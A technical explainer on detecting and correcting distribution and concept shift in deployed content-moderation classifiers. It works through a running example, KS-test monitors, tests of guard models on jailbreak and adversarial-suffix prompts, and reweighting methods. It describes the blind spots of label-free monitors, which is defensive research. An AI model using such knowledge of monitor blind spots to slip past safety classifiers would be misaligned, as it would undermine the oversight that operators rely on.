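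The remaining combination, similar inputs and a rule with low error on both distributions, does suffice, because it makes both *d* and λ small. From unlabelled data, an operator can check whether the inputs are similar but not whether such a rule exists.

Unlabelled data can still replace many labels if the learner relies on an assumption about the labels and that assumption is true. Ben-David and Urner's *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* shows that, even under very strong assumptions about how source and deployment are related, the number of examples a learner needs can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. In some of the settings studied, however, most of those examples can be unlabelled deployment inputs, and the labelled source sample can stay at its usual size.

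### Measuring the label change by optimal transport

λ is a poor measure of concept shift because it combines the effects of label noise, changed labels and a limited choice of rules. Another bound by Ben-David and colleagues has a separate term for the change in labels, which is the average difference between an input's old and new chances of being unsafe. They average over source or deployment inputs, whichever gives the smaller result. For Stage 2, this term is 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.18.

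Chen and Xia (2025) object in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* that this average has no definite value when source and deployment inputs do not fully overlap, as with the new scam described earlier. To solve this, they compare each deployment input with nearby source inputs.

Optimal transport selects the pairs. The source distribution is like heaps of sand that must be rearranged into the heaps of the deployment distribution with as little carrying as possible. The best plan leaves sand in place where it can and otherwise tends to move it to nearby heaps. Each movement pairs a source input with a deployment input. The measure of concept shift, S_cpt, is the average difference in label probabilities over these pairs, weighted by the amount of sand that moves or stays. A small penalty added to the quantity being minimized ensures that only one plan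 is optimal, so S_cpt has a definite value even when the two distributions do not overlap.

With the error rate as the loss, their bound is

ε_D(*h*) ≤ ε_S(*h*) + L_h S_cov + S_cpt

where S_cov is the cost of the transport plan, and L_h is the most that the classifier's output can change per unit of distance between inputs. To apply this to the running example, leave out the small penalty and place A, B and C at positions 0, 1 and 2 on a line. The cheapest plan moves 0.2 of the messages from A to B, so S_cov = 0.2. The rule "block C" changes from 0 to 1 between neighbouring positions, so L_h = 1. In Stage 2,

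S_cpt = 0.3 × |0.80 − 0.20| + 0.2 × |0.80 − 0.02| = 0.336

The bound is 0.077 + 0.2 + 0.336 = 0.613, slightly tighter than 0.647. In Stage 1 it is 0.313, compared with 0.467.

But S_cpt is 0.2 × |0.20 − 0.02| = 0.036 in Stage 1, even though no label has changed, because the plan pairs some ordinary messages with borderline ones. The plan would also pair the new scam messages with the ordinary ones they replaced, making S_cpt 0.1 × |0.95 − 0.02| = 0.093. S_cpt can therefore be calculated without overlap, but its value can reflect missing coverage as well as a change of policy.

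The estimator for S_cpt compares the labels of paired examples, so it needs labelled samples from both source and deployment. The two-stage argument therefore still applies. The 2025 paper's conclusion refers to accurate error prediction before deployment, but an operator with enough deployment labels to estimate S_cpt can also use them to measure the classifier's error directly. Beyond this measurement, the bound divides the error into a part due to inputs and a part due to labels.

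Noisy labels also inflate the estimate. Two labels for the same type of message can differ by chance, and for B under the source policy they differ 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the time. Even if source and deployment were identical, the estimator would return about 0.13 for the running example instead of 0. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) proves that this bias vanishes when each input has one fixed label and is small when the inputs predict the labels well. In borderline moderation cases, the inputs often don't predict the labels well.

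In their 2026 paper, Chen and Xia tested the bound on enzymes and images. A network trained on 60 enzyme families predicted the temperatures at which proteins in 120 other families lose their structure. The estimated bound followed the actual error closely, and Chen and Xia attribute the network's failures mainly to the relation between inputs and outcomes, which differs between families. On an object-recognition dataset that mixes photographs with drawings, the bound was much looser but still rose and fell with the error. Chen and Xia did not test the bound on moderation data.

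### Assumptions that could supply the missing information

One can object that the two-stage argument allows the labels to change arbitrarily, whereas real changes have some structure. Any assumption that excludes one of the two stages would indeed settle what to do with borderline messages. The force of the objection therefore depends on whether such an assumption is plausible for safety labels and whether the change leaves a trace in the inputs.

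Gradual change can help when such a trace exists. Suppose drug sellers on a forum replace an old slang word with "umbrella" over a year, and for several months many posts contain both words. The classifier recognises those posts by the old word. If developers retrain it on its own pseudo-labels, it can learn that "umbrella" also indicates a sale, and it will still recognise the posts after the old word disappears. If all the sellers switched overnight, no post would contain both words, so the classifier could not learn the new word this way.

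When a change in the labels leaves no trace in the unlabelled data, a gradual change only gives the operator more time before the old rule becomes wrong. Suppose B's chance of being unsafe rises from 0.20 to 0.80 in monthly steps of 0.10 while the mix of messages stays the same. The unlabelled data are then identical every month, and B's pseudo-label remains "safe". An operator who knows that the chance cannot rise faster than this can safely keep the old rule for three months, until B reaches 0.50. In the fourth month, the old rule could add 0.5 × (0.60 − 0.40) = 0.10 in avoidable error. Slow change is plausible for slang and annotators' habits, but a revised policy usually takes effect on a fixed date.

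Unlabelled data can be more useful when the form of the change is known. Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable Joint Shift Revisited*, agrees that meaningful prediction of deployment labels is impossible without assumptions, and works out what several assumptions allow. Under covariate shift, each kind of message keeps its old chance of being unsafe. Under label shift, the mix of unlabelled messages can reveal how the share of unsafe messages has changed. Unlabelled data can also sometimes rule out label shift. In the running example, B makes up 36% of unsafe source messages and 29% of safe ones, so under label shift it could not exceed 36% of all messages. It makes up 50% of messages in both stages, which rules out label shift but does not help to distinguish the stages.

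Factorizable joint shift is a broader assumption that combines the two. It says that the ratio of deployment to source probability is a factor for the input multiplied by a factor for the label. For safety labels, the odds of "unsafe" then change by the same multiple for every message, as they might if new annotators were equally stricter about everything. Stage 2 doesn't fit this assumption, because B's odds rise sixteenfold while those of A and C stay the same. Tasche notes that even when the assumption holds, unlabelled data do not determine the shift uniquely. In the running example, every multiple is compatible with the observed mix of messages.

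Tasche also analyses the constraint that the label factor must equal the actual change in label shares, which narrows the possibilities. An algorithm can then start from the source shares, compute the mix of messages they imply, adjust the shares to bring that mix closer to the observed one, and repeat. On the running example, it settles on 27% unsafe messages and a chance of 0.31 for B. The true share is 20% in Stage 1 and 50% in Stage 2, so this single answer is wrong in both stages. Any assumption about the form of change needs justification. Label shift is plausible for a coordinated campaign under an unchanged policy, but there is little reason to expect a policy revision aimed at one category of content to change all odds equally.

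Labelled data from several sources can show how labels and inputs tend to change together. Suppose a company has labelled data from many forums, and borderline messages are usually unsafe where they make up half the traffic but usually safe where they make up less. For a new forum with 50% borderline messages, Stage 2 would then be the better guess. This assumes that the new forum follows the same pattern.

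Ng and colleagues prove that unlabelled deployment data determine the new relation between inputs and labels if hidden variables generate the inputs, the sources differ in sufficiently many ways, and only a few underlying quantities change between them. The theorem requires at least 2*n* + *m* + 1 sources for *n* hidden variables with *m* direct links, so even two variables need at least five. In their experiments on two image datasets, each test had only three labelled sources. Their method was about one percentage point more accurate than the best earlier one on the first dataset, which shows that it can be useful but does not confirm that the theorem's conditions held. The task was also to name the object in a picture, and the correct name is the same whether the picture is a photograph or a sketch.

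The proof relies on features that the label influences, because a changed label can affect the inputs only through them. This assumption could suit a classifier that detects whether a sender intends harm, since the intention affects what the sender writes. Under a content policy, however, moderators apply the rule to messages that people have already written, so a revision can affect the inputs only once users learn of it and begin to write differently.

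## What monitoring can and cannot notice

Unlabelled data cannot supply the new labels, but an operator might still hope for a warning that the labels have changed. A monitor can track four quantities: the inputs, the classifier's scores, an estimate of its error rate, and the error rate that people find when they label a sample of deployment messages (an audit). In the running example, these behave as follows:

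| Quantity | Source | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs: share of borderline messages | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Scores: average | 0.167 | 0.203 | 0.203 |
| Estimated error | 0.077 | 0.113 | 0.113 |
| Audited error | 0.077 | 0.113 | 0.413 |

Only the audit detects the policy revision. The estimated error comes from the classifier's own probabilities, with a message of score *p* adding the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*. This estimate is exactly right in Stage 1 but 0.300 too low in Stage 2, because the classifier still gives borderline messages a 0.20 chance of being unsafe.

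*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) reports the same pattern in two other domains. When only P(Y|X) changed, the label-free signals did not change at all in any time window. The paper also cites Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues' *A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors* (2024) as evidence of the same limit.

A "concept drift detector" may be unable to detect concept shift, because researchers who study data streams often use "concept drift" for any change over time, including a change in the inputs alone. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025), for example, defines its task as testing whether P(X) has changed. According to *Time to Retrain?* (2024), label-free detectors assume that changes in the inputs and changes in the labels often happen together. This is plausible when a word acquires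 a coded meaning, because people then use the word more often, but it is less plausible on the day a company revises its policy, when the labels change and the inputs may not.

Inputs and scores can also give different warnings. If the new scam described earlier makes up 10% of messages, the error rate rises from 0.077 to 0.170, but the distribution of scores stays the same because the classifier scores the scam like the ordinary messages it replaces. A monitor that compares the texts or their embeddings could detect the scam. But input monitors also raise alarms for many changes that do not affect the classifier. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) reduces these false alarms by counting only inputs that the classifier is uncertain about. In the running example, these could be the borderline messages, whose share rises in Stage 1 and stays the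 same in Stage 2.

### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on a sliding window

The two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test is a common way to check whether two sets of numbers have the same distribution. Applied to a stream of scores, it works like this:

1. Save the scores of the first *w* messages as the reference.
2. Keep a window of the latest *w* scores, dropping the oldest whenever a new one arrives.
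3. For every possible score *s*, compute the share of reference scores at or below *s* and the share of window scores at or below *s*.
4. Find the largest difference between the two shares. This is the KS statistic, *D*.
5. Raise an alarm if *D* exceeds a threshold.

In the running example, 60% of source messages and 40% of Stage 1 messages score 0.02 or less. In both groups, 90% score 0.20 or less and all score 0.95 or less. The largest difference between the two groups' shares is therefore *D* = 0.2.

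For a single comparison with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the textbook threshold is about 1.36 × √(2/*w*). This is 0.19 for windows of 100 messages and 0.086 for windows of 500. In Stage 1, the test would raise an alarm only about half the time with 100 messages, but almost always with 500. A sliding window makes a new comparison with every message, so false alarms become more likely. Operators therefore need a higher threshold, which they can choose by running the monitor on streams that contain no shift.

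Suppose the operator investigates the Stage 1 alarm, finds that the old rule is still the best one, and saves the Stage 1 scores as the new reference. When the policy changes, the scores keep the same distribution, so *D* differs from 0 only by chance and no new alarm occurs. If the operator had kept the old reference, *D* would have stayed near 0.2 and the old alarm would have continued. The monitor therefore warns of the unavoidable rise in error from 0.077 to 0.113, but not of the later rise to 0.413, which the operator could avoid.

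An alarm can even go off when the error rate has fallen. If borderline messages dropped from 30% to 10% of traffic and ordinary messages replaced them, *D* would again be 0.2, but the error rate would fall from 0.077 to 0.041.

### Tests on four safety classifiers

In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested this kind of monitor on four classifiers: two small text classifiers based on DeBERTa, and the guard models Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. The paper is a single-author preprint, and its current version lists nineteen corrections to the previous one. One fixes how the KS code counted tied scores, which matters because safety classifiers give many messages almost the same score near 0. Rerunning the main experiment changed the number of detections only from 693 to 694.

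Each test stream began with 500 harmless prompts, followed by 300 prompts of one shifted type:

- paraphrases of harmful prompts
- prompts in Singlish, a mixed form of English spoken in Singapore
- harmful passages inside long conversations
- jailbreak prompts from public collections
- harmful prompts with suffixes optimised to fool a classifier

Leong ran every combination of classifier and shift with 20 random seeds and two window sizes, 100 and 200, for a total of 800 runs. For each classifier, he ran 50 streams without a shift, recorded the highest *D* in each, and set the threshold at the 97th percentile of these values.

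A run counted as a control-validated detection if the monitor raised an alarm after the shift began and raised none on a paired stream without a shift. Of the 800 runs, 694 (86.8%) met this standard. The monitor raised an alarm on every shifted stream, but in the other 106 runs it raised one before the shift began, on the paired stream, or both. With a window of 100, the average delay in successful runs was 39.7 prompts. Delays depended on the combination of classifier and shift. For paraphrases, they averaged 28 prompts with the main DeBERTa classifier and 86 with ShieldGemma.

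These results provide little evidence about whether the monitor can detect a failing classifier. The streams switched from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, so Leong warns that the experiment detects "a constructed score change, not accuracy loss". Even a perfect classifier that scored harmless prompts 0 and harmful prompts 1 would have set off the alarm. In the long-conversation condition, the software cut each text to its first 1,000 characters, so 200 of the 300 texts contained only the harmless opening. The monitor still raised alarms, although for those texts it was responding to harmless material.

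The false-alarm rate on paired streams ranged from 2.0% to 9.5%, depending on the classifier. These streams shared prompts with the streams Leong used to set the thresholds, so they are not an independent test. They also came from a single dataset. When Leong ran the DeBERTa monitor on a mixture of ordinary prompts, code, creative writing and longer conversations, its false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the threshold on a representative sample of the mixture lowered the rate to 2.6%. Before the test, Leong had removed every prompt that the classifier scored above 0.5, including 62% of the creative-writing prompts. Real traffic would contain those prompts, so it could vary more.

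Shifts that affect a small share of traffic are harder to detect. In a simulation with DeBERTa, shifted prompts had to make up 20% of the traffic before the KS monitor detected them in at least 80% of streams. CUSUM, a method that adds up small deviations over time, could detect a 4% share, but needed about 930 prompts. Its false-alarm rate on mixed traffic is unclear, because it was nearly 100% in one run and 6.6% in another.

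### Adapting to a shift without new labels

After an alarm, Leong also tried to adjust the classifiers' outputs without collecting new labels. He used conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible labels for each input and aims to include the true label at a chosen rate, here 90%. The share of examples whose set contains the true label is called coverage. The basic method has three steps:

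1. Take examples with known labels and compute 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to each true label.
2. Choose a cut-off that about 90% of these values do not exceed.
3. For each new input, include every label for which the same calculation gives a value at or below the cut-off.

A set that contains both "safe" and "unsafe", or neither, means that the system abstains.

A shift can lower coverage because the labelled examples no longer resemble the new inputs. The usual correction for covariate shift is to weight each labelled example by its density ratio (its probability in deployment divided by its probability in the source data). Leong estimated these ratios by training a logistic regression to distinguish source from deployment embeddings, and limited the weights to between 0.1 and 10.

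This step failed for three of the four classifiers. The regression separated the two groups perfectly and estimated a near-zero probability that the labelled source examples would occur in deployment. Nearly all 300 received the minimum weight of 0.1, and equal weights don't change the examples' relative importance, so the correction had almost no effect.

A likely reason is that the embeddings had between 768 and 4,096 dimensions, while the regression had only a few hundred examples. With so many dimensions, a regression can separate groups that differ only by chance. Leong tested this on one of the small classifiers by randomly dividing examples from the same distribution into two groups. The regression assigned 94% of its training examples to the correct group, but its AUROC on new examples was 0.53, close to guessing. The main DeBERTa classifier also has 768 dimensions but did not have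 this problem, so the number of dimensions does not fully explain it.

Reducing the embeddings to 32 dimensions partly repaired the method. Leong used principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of coordinates that vary most, and kept between 82% and 91% of the variation. On the jailbreak prompts, coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. With 64 dimensions, the correction failed again for ShieldGemma, and with 128 it failed for both classifiers.

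The higher coverage doesn't necessarily mean better decisions, because a set containing both labels is always correct but doesn't tell an operator what to do. Leong did not measure how often the sets contained both labels. The labelled examples were also all harmless, while the shifted examples all had the label "harmful", so the experiment did not test covariate shift alone.

### Which of DriftGuard's signals need labels

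Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *DriftGuard*, combined several monitors with a method for updating a toxicity classifier. In one experiment they tested the classifier on Civil Comments from 2017 after training it on earlier comments. In the other they trained it on Jigsaw, a dataset of toxic comments, and tested it on DynaHate, whose examples people had written to be difficult for hate-speech classifiers. Some monitors compare texts or classifier outputs, while others depend on human judgments:

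| Change the monitor measures | Needs human labels? | Civil Comments | DynaHate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between old and new texts | No | 0.0775, no alarm | 0.2796, no alarm |
| Classifier's uncertainty | No | +0.0065, no alarm | +0.2188, alarm |
| Average toxicity score | No | −0.0007, no alarm | −, see note below |
| Share predicted toxic | No | −0.0011, no alarm | +0.1653, alarm |
| Share of attacks on identity groups | Yes | +0.0325, alarm | No data |
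| Average identity-attack rating | Yes | +0.0313, alarm | No data |
| Share of comments that are toxic and missed | Yes | +0.0123, alarm | +0.1311, alarm |

Note: on DynaHate the average toxicity score rose by 0.1409, which also set off an alarm.

On Civil Comments, only the monitors that need human labels raised an alarm, so an operator without fresh labels would have received no warning. Xin and colleagues present this result as evidence that monitoring the overall distribution of text is not enough. The DynaHate shift was large enough to affect the classifier's outputs, so several label-free monitors detected it. Neither experiment isolates concept shift, since the comments themselves also changed. Each monitor made only one comparison per experiment, so the results do not give a false-alarm rate.

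After an alarm, DriftGuard retrains a small set of added weights on 800 labelled examples. The selection, called hard-mix, favours toxic comments that the classifier is likely to miss, along with harmless ones it is likely to flag and uncertain cases. Xin and colleagues compared it with no update and with 800 random examples balanced between toxic and non-toxic:

| Update | Recall, Civil Comments | Accuracy, Civil Comments | Recall, DynaHate | Accuracy, DynaHate |
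|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.845 | 0.815 | 0.711 | 0.557 |
| Random, balanced | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.817 | 0.586 |
| Hard-mix | 0.878 | 0.833 | 0.852 | 0.601 |

Hard-mix had the highest recall on both datasets, but its reported accuracy advantage on Civil Comments is doubtful. The other published figures imply that half of the test comments were toxic and that hard-mix had an accuracy of about 0.823, the same as random selection. The paper also reports a lower share of missed toxic comments among all test comments for random selection, 0.050 compared with 0.061 for hard-mix. But if half the comments were toxic, a recall of 0.850 implies a share of 0.075.

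On DynaHate, false positives rose along with recall. About 55% of the test examples were toxic, so the reported recall and accuracy imply that the share of harmless posts flagged rose from about 63% to 71%. Flagging every post would have given perfect recall and about 55% accuracy.

Some of the improvement may also come from a new threshold. Xin and colleagues used labelled examples from the new data to choose thresholds for the updated classifiers, but the classifier without an update kept its threshold from the old data. Changing that threshold alone might have raised its recall. The update also needs more than 800 labels, because finding toxic comments that the classifier misses requires labelling the pool they are selected from. For DynaHate, this pool had 3,000 examples, half of them reserved for choosing the threshold.

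### How many messages an audit needs

An audit can detect a large concept shift with few labels. Suppose annotators label 23 random messages under the current policy, and the operator investigates if the classifier got six or more wrong. If the true error rate is still 0.113, as in Stage 1, the sample would contain 2.6 errors on average, and the chance of a false alarm is about 4%. If the rate has risen to 0.413, as in Stage 2, the average would be 9.5 errors, and the chance of missing the rise is also about 4%.

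If the operator knows which messages the revision might affect, even fewer labels are enough. The old rule's error rate on borderline messages rises from 0.20 to 0.80 after the revision. If the operator labels seven of these messages and raises an alarm at four or more errors, the chance of a false alarm is about 3%, and the chance of missing the change is also about 3%.

Smaller changes need much larger samples. For an old error rate *p*₀ that the operator already knows and a new rate *p*₁, the approximate number of random messages needed to keep both kinds of mistake at 5% is

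*n* = [1.645 × (√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]²

If the policy revision affected 5% of messages instead of 50%, the error rate would rise from 0.113 to 0.143, and the audit would need about 1,340 messages. Halving the size of a change roughly quadruples the number of messages needed to detect it.

The same formula helps to interpret DriftGuard's alarm for missed toxic comments, which Xin and colleagues set at a rise of 0.005 in the miss rate. With an old rate of about 0.065, reliably detecting a rise that small would take about 27,000 labelled comments, but the test set had 6,500. Detecting the rise of 0.0123 that they observed on Civil Comments would take about 4,700, so that rise is less likely to be due to chance.

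Rare violations need large samples for a different reason: most samples contain none. If one message in 1,000 is a violation that the classifier misses, the chance that *n* random messages contain no such violation is 0.999ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, this must be at most 0.05:

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

About 3,000 labels give a good chance of finding at least one example, but are too few to estimate the rate precisely. Distinguishing a rate of one in 1,000 from two in 1,000 would take about 16,000 labels.

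These figures assume a random sample of all messages. In the running example, reviewing only blocked messages would not reveal the change, because all the new errors are among messages that the classifier lets through. The old rule blocks only plainly harmful messages, and 5% of those are safe both before and after the policy revision. The annotators must also apply the revised policy, because labels based on the old one would still give an error rate of 0.113.

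An operator could save labels by using a label-free monitor to decide when to audit. *Request-and-Reverify* (2018) proposes a two-stage test for settings where labels are expensive. But if the operator requests labels only after a change in the inputs or scores, Stage 1 of the running example would trigger an audit and Stage 2 would not. A company can schedule an audit for the date it revises its own policy. Changes in slang or in users' behaviour have no such date, and only regular audits can detect those that leave the inputs and scores unchanged.

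## Reweighting: counting source examples differently

An operator who has found a shift still has thousands of labelled source examples. Reweighting keeps these examples and their labels but changes how much each one counts. In the running example, borderline messages make up 30% of the source data and 50% of deployment traffic, so each borderline source example would count as 0.5/0.3 = 1.667 examples. Weights that depend only on the message correct for covariate shift but not for concept shift. Weights that also depend on the message's label can correct for both, but estimating them requires labelled deployment data.

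### Importance weighting

Let L(*h*(x), y) be the loss when a rule *h* meets an input x whose label is y. If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, the average loss is the error rate. In deployment, the average loss is

R_D(*h*) = Σ P_D(x) P_D(y|x) L(*h*(x), y)

where the sum runs over all inputs and labels. A developer without deployment labels cannot compute this directly, but two steps turn it into an average over the source data.

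1. Multiply and divide by P_S(x):

   R_D(*h*) = Σ P_S(x) [P_D(x) / P_S(x)] P_D(y|x) L(*h*(x), y)

2. Replace P_D(y|x) with P_S(y|x), and write w(x) for the ratio in square brackets:

   R_D(*h*) = Σ P_S(x) P_S(y|x) w(x) L(*h*(x), y)

The last line is the average source loss with each example's loss multiplied by w(x). This is importance weighting, which Shimodaira (2000) applied to covariate shift in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*.

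Step 1 requires the source data to overlap with the deployment data, which is the sufficient support condition described earlier. Step 2 requires P(Y|X) to be the same in source and deployment. A policy revision makes step 2 false, and the later calculation would not reveal the mistake.

In the running example, the weights are 0.4/0.6 = 0.667 for A, 0.5/0.3 = 1.667 for B and 0.1/0.1 = 1 for C. The source errors of the rule "block C" were 0.012 from A, 0.060 from B and 0.005 from C. Their weighted sum is

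0.667 × 0.012 + 1.667 × 0.060 + 1 × 0.005 = 0.008 + 0.100 + 0.005 = 0.113

This is exactly the true error in Stage 1. The weights and the estimate are the same in Stage 2, where the estimate is too low by B's share of traffic multiplied by the change in B's chance of being unsafe, 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.300. In Stage 2 it also ranks the rules wrongly:

| Rule | Reweighted estimate, both stages | True error, Stage 1 | True error, Stage 2 |
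|---|---|---|---|
| Block C | 0.113 | 0.113 | 0.413 |
| Block B and C | 0.413 | 0.413 | 0.113 |

A developer who trained on the weighted examples would therefore keep the old rule in both stages.

Even under pure covariate shift, the weights don't always change the classifier. Shimodaira showed that when the model is correctly specified, meaning it can represent the true relation between inputs and labels, unweighted training is the best choice for large samples. The classifier in the running example can treat A, B and C separately, so the mix of messages doesn't affect the best decision for each type.

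Weights matter more when a classifier is too simple to tell some groups of messages apart. Suppose it cannot tell B from C and must block both or neither. On the source data, letting both through gives an error rate of 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.155, and blocking both gives 0.3 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.245, so unweighted training lets both through. If the borderline messages (B) then fall to 10% of traffic, the error rates become 0.115 and 0.085, and blocking both is better. Giving each B example a weight of 1/3 in training would produce the better rule without any new labels.

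### Estimating the ratio

Developers rarely know P_S(x) and P_D(x) for real text. MIT's *6.7900 Fall 2024* (2024), a set of lecture notes on machine learning, describes a way to estimate the ratio without estimating either probability. The developer mixes equal numbers of source and deployment inputs and trains a second classifier to predict which of the two distributions each input came from. If Q(D|x) is the predicted probability of "deployment" and Q(S|x) the probability of "source", then

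w(x) = Q(D|x) / Q(S|x)

For a borderline message, an ideal classifier of this kind would output Q(D|B) = 0.5/(0.3 + 0.5) = 0.625, so the correct weight is 0.625/0.375 = 1.667. If the developer uses ten times as many source inputs as deployment inputs, the ratio will be ten times too small, and they have to multiply it by ten.

This method depends on the second classifier making mistakes. If it separates the two groups perfectly, it gives every source example a Q(D|x) of 0 and therefore a weight of 0, so the weighted loss is 0 for every rule. Setting a minimum weight only makes all the weights equal, as happened in Leong's experiment.

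The separation may come from the large number of dimensions, as it probably did there, or from a real lack of overlap, in which case the true weights are also 0. If the developer tests the second classifier on fresh inputs, only a real difference will persist.

Even correct weights have a cost, because a few heavily weighted examples can dominate the average. The effective sample size measures this loss:

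*n*_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

It is roughly the number of equally weighted examples that would give an equally precise estimate. For a large sample, the share of examples that remains is 1 / Σ [P_D(x)² / P_S(x)], which in Stage 1 is

1 / (0.4²/0.6 + 0.5²/0.3 + 0.1²/0.1) = 1/1.2 = 0.83

So 10,000 weighted source examples are worth about 8,300 ordinary ones.

### Correcting for label shift

Under label shift, the weights depend only on the label: w(y) = P_D(y)/P_S(y). The difficulty is that P_D(y), the share of each label in deployment, is unknown. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, estimate the weights from the decisions of an existing classifier. They use its confusion matrix, a table of how often each decision occurs together with each true label. For the rule "block C" on the source data, the table is

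| Decision | Unsafe | Safe |
|---|---|---|
| Block | 0.095 | 0.005 |
| Let through | 0.072 | 0.828 |

If P(X|Y) stays the same, the classifier blocks the same fraction of unsafe messages as before, and the same fraction of safe ones. Only the numbers of unsafe and safe messages change. The share of deployment messages that it blocks must then satisfy

blocked share = 0.095 w(unsafe) + 0.005 w(safe)

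and a second equation of the same form holds for messages it lets through. The operator can count both shares without any deployment labels and solve the two equations for the two weights.

Suppose a coordinated campaign doubles the share of unsafe messages from 0.167 to 0.334, with P(X|Y) unchanged. The classifier would then block 19.4% of messages instead of 10%. Solving the equations gives the correct weights, w(unsafe) = 2 and w(safe) = 0.80. The developer can retrain with these weights or put them into the earlier formula from Bayes' rule. Under that formula, B's chance of being unsafe rises from 0.20 to 0.38, so letting B through is still the better decision.

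The classifier used for this estimate can be inaccurate or biased. Lipton and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the true weights as the samples grow if three conditions hold:

- P(X|Y) is the same in source and deployment.
- Every label that occurs in deployment also occurs in the source data.
- The confusion matrix is invertible. With two labels, this means that the classifier blocks unsafe and safe messages at different rates.

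The running example violates the condition on P(X|Y). In both stages, plainly harmful messages are still 10% of traffic, so the classifier still blocks 10% of messages. The equations therefore give weights of exactly 1, and the method still estimates the unsafe share at 0.167. The true share is 0.203 in Stage 1 and 0.503 in Stage 2. Lipton and colleagues also propose a test for label shift that compares the classifier's decisions before and after deployment. It would not detect a shift in either stage, because the share of blocked messages has not changed.

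The invertibility condition can also nearly fail. With two labels, the estimated unsafe share is

(blocked share − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

where the false-positive rate is the share of safe messages that the classifier blocks. For the rule "block C", the denominator is 0.57 − 0.006 ≈ 0.56, so a sampling error of one percentage point in the blocked share changes the estimate by about 1.8 points. If a much weaker classifier had a recall only 0.05 above its false-positive rate, the same sampling error would change the estimate by 20 points.

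Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues (2019) address this instability in *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts*. They point out that weights estimated from small samples can be arbitrarily bad, and that ignoring them may then be better. Their method penalises large estimated shifts, then moves each weight only part of the way from 1 to its estimate. How far it moves depends on how much data the developer has. They report that, with few deployment examples from the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10, partial weights improved accuracy by at least 10% over both full weights and no weights.

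Lipton and colleagues call label shift a natural assumption when the label causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms. A policy revision changes which messages belong to each label, so the assumption fails for the affected messages.

### Weights on inputs and labels together

In the derivation of importance weighting, only step 2 assumed that P(Y|X) stays the same. A developer can avoid that assumption by applying step 1 to the whole pair of input and label:

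w(x, y) = P_D(x, y) / P_S(x, y)

The average source loss with these weights equals the deployment loss under any kind of shift, provided that every pair of input and label that occurs in deployment also occurs in the source data. In Stage 2, the weights for borderline messages are

w(B, unsafe) = (0.5 × 0.80) / (0.3 × 0.20) = 0.40/0.06 = 6.67

w(B, safe) = (0.5 × 0.20) / (0.3 × 0.80) = 0.10/0.24 = 0.417

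The weights for A and C remain 0.667 and 1. The weighted error of the old rule is now 0.667 × 0.012 + 6.67 × 0.060 + 1 × 0.005 = 0.413, which is correct. The weighted error of the rule that also blocks B is 0.113, so training with these weights would lead to the right decision.

These weights work by making the minority of borderline messages that were already unsafe under the old policy count for more. In a source sample of 10,000 messages, 600 unsafe borderline messages stand in for 40% of deployment traffic. The effective sample size falls accordingly, because Σ P_D(x, y)² / P_S(x, y) is now 3.075:

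1/3.075 = 0.33

The 10,000 source examples have an effective sample size of about 3,300, compared with 8,300 in Stage 1. If only 1% of borderline source messages had been unsafe, 30 examples would have had to represent the same 40% of traffic, with a weight of 133 each, and the effective sample size would have been below 2% of the total. If none had been unsafe, no finite weight could have made the source examples represent that traffic.

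Clear policies make this problem worse. Before the forum described earlier banned posts that name a private person's employer, its moderators probably marked such posts as unsafe only if they also contained something else, such as a threat. The source data would then contain no unsafe example of a post that names an employer but is otherwise harmless. Giving more weight to the threatening posts would teach the classifier about threats, which the old rules already covered. The running example avoids this difficulty only because it treats all borderline messages as alike.

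The joint weights also require deployment labels, since P_D(x, y) includes the new labelling rule. In the running example, a developer with enough labels to estimate B's new chance could choose the better rule without using the weights. Joint weighting is more useful for a large model that needs far more examples than the developer can label under the new rule, because the old examples can supply most of the training data.

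### Dynamic importance weighting

*Rethinking Importance Weighting for Deep Learning under Distribution Shift* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2020) describes a circular problem in estimating joint weights for images or text. Raw inputs have too many dimensions for the usual estimation methods, so the developer needs a trained network to extract useful features. But the developer needs the weights to train that network well. If the network is first trained without them, its features reflect the source labels, including the wrong ones.

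Their method, dynamic importance weighting, estimates the weights and trains the classifier in alternation. It needs a large source set and a small labelled set from the deployment distribution. After initial training with equal weights, it repeats these steps:

1. Draw a small batch from each set.
2. Compute the classifier's loss on every example in both batches.
3. Choose weights for the source batch so that its weighted losses have nearly the same distribution as the losses in the deployment batch.
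4. Update the classifier using the weighted source losses.

The losses can reveal concept shift because each depends on an example's label as well as its input. If the deployment batch contains many borderline messages labelled unsafe, the old classifier will have many losses of −ln 0.20 = 1.61. Step 3 then increases the weights of source examples with similar losses, which in the running example are the unsafe borderline messages. Matching only the network's internal features would ignore the label, and as Fang and colleagues point out, ignoring it is correct only if P(Y|X) has not changed.

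Fang and colleagues also tested a version that matches features separately within each label and multiplies the result by the change in that label's share. In Stage 2, unsafe messages are 3.01 times as common as in the source, and borderline messages are 2.21 times as common among unsafe messages, so an unsafe borderline message again gets a weight of 6.67. Dividing a small batch by label leaves few examples in each part, so they recommend matching losses instead.

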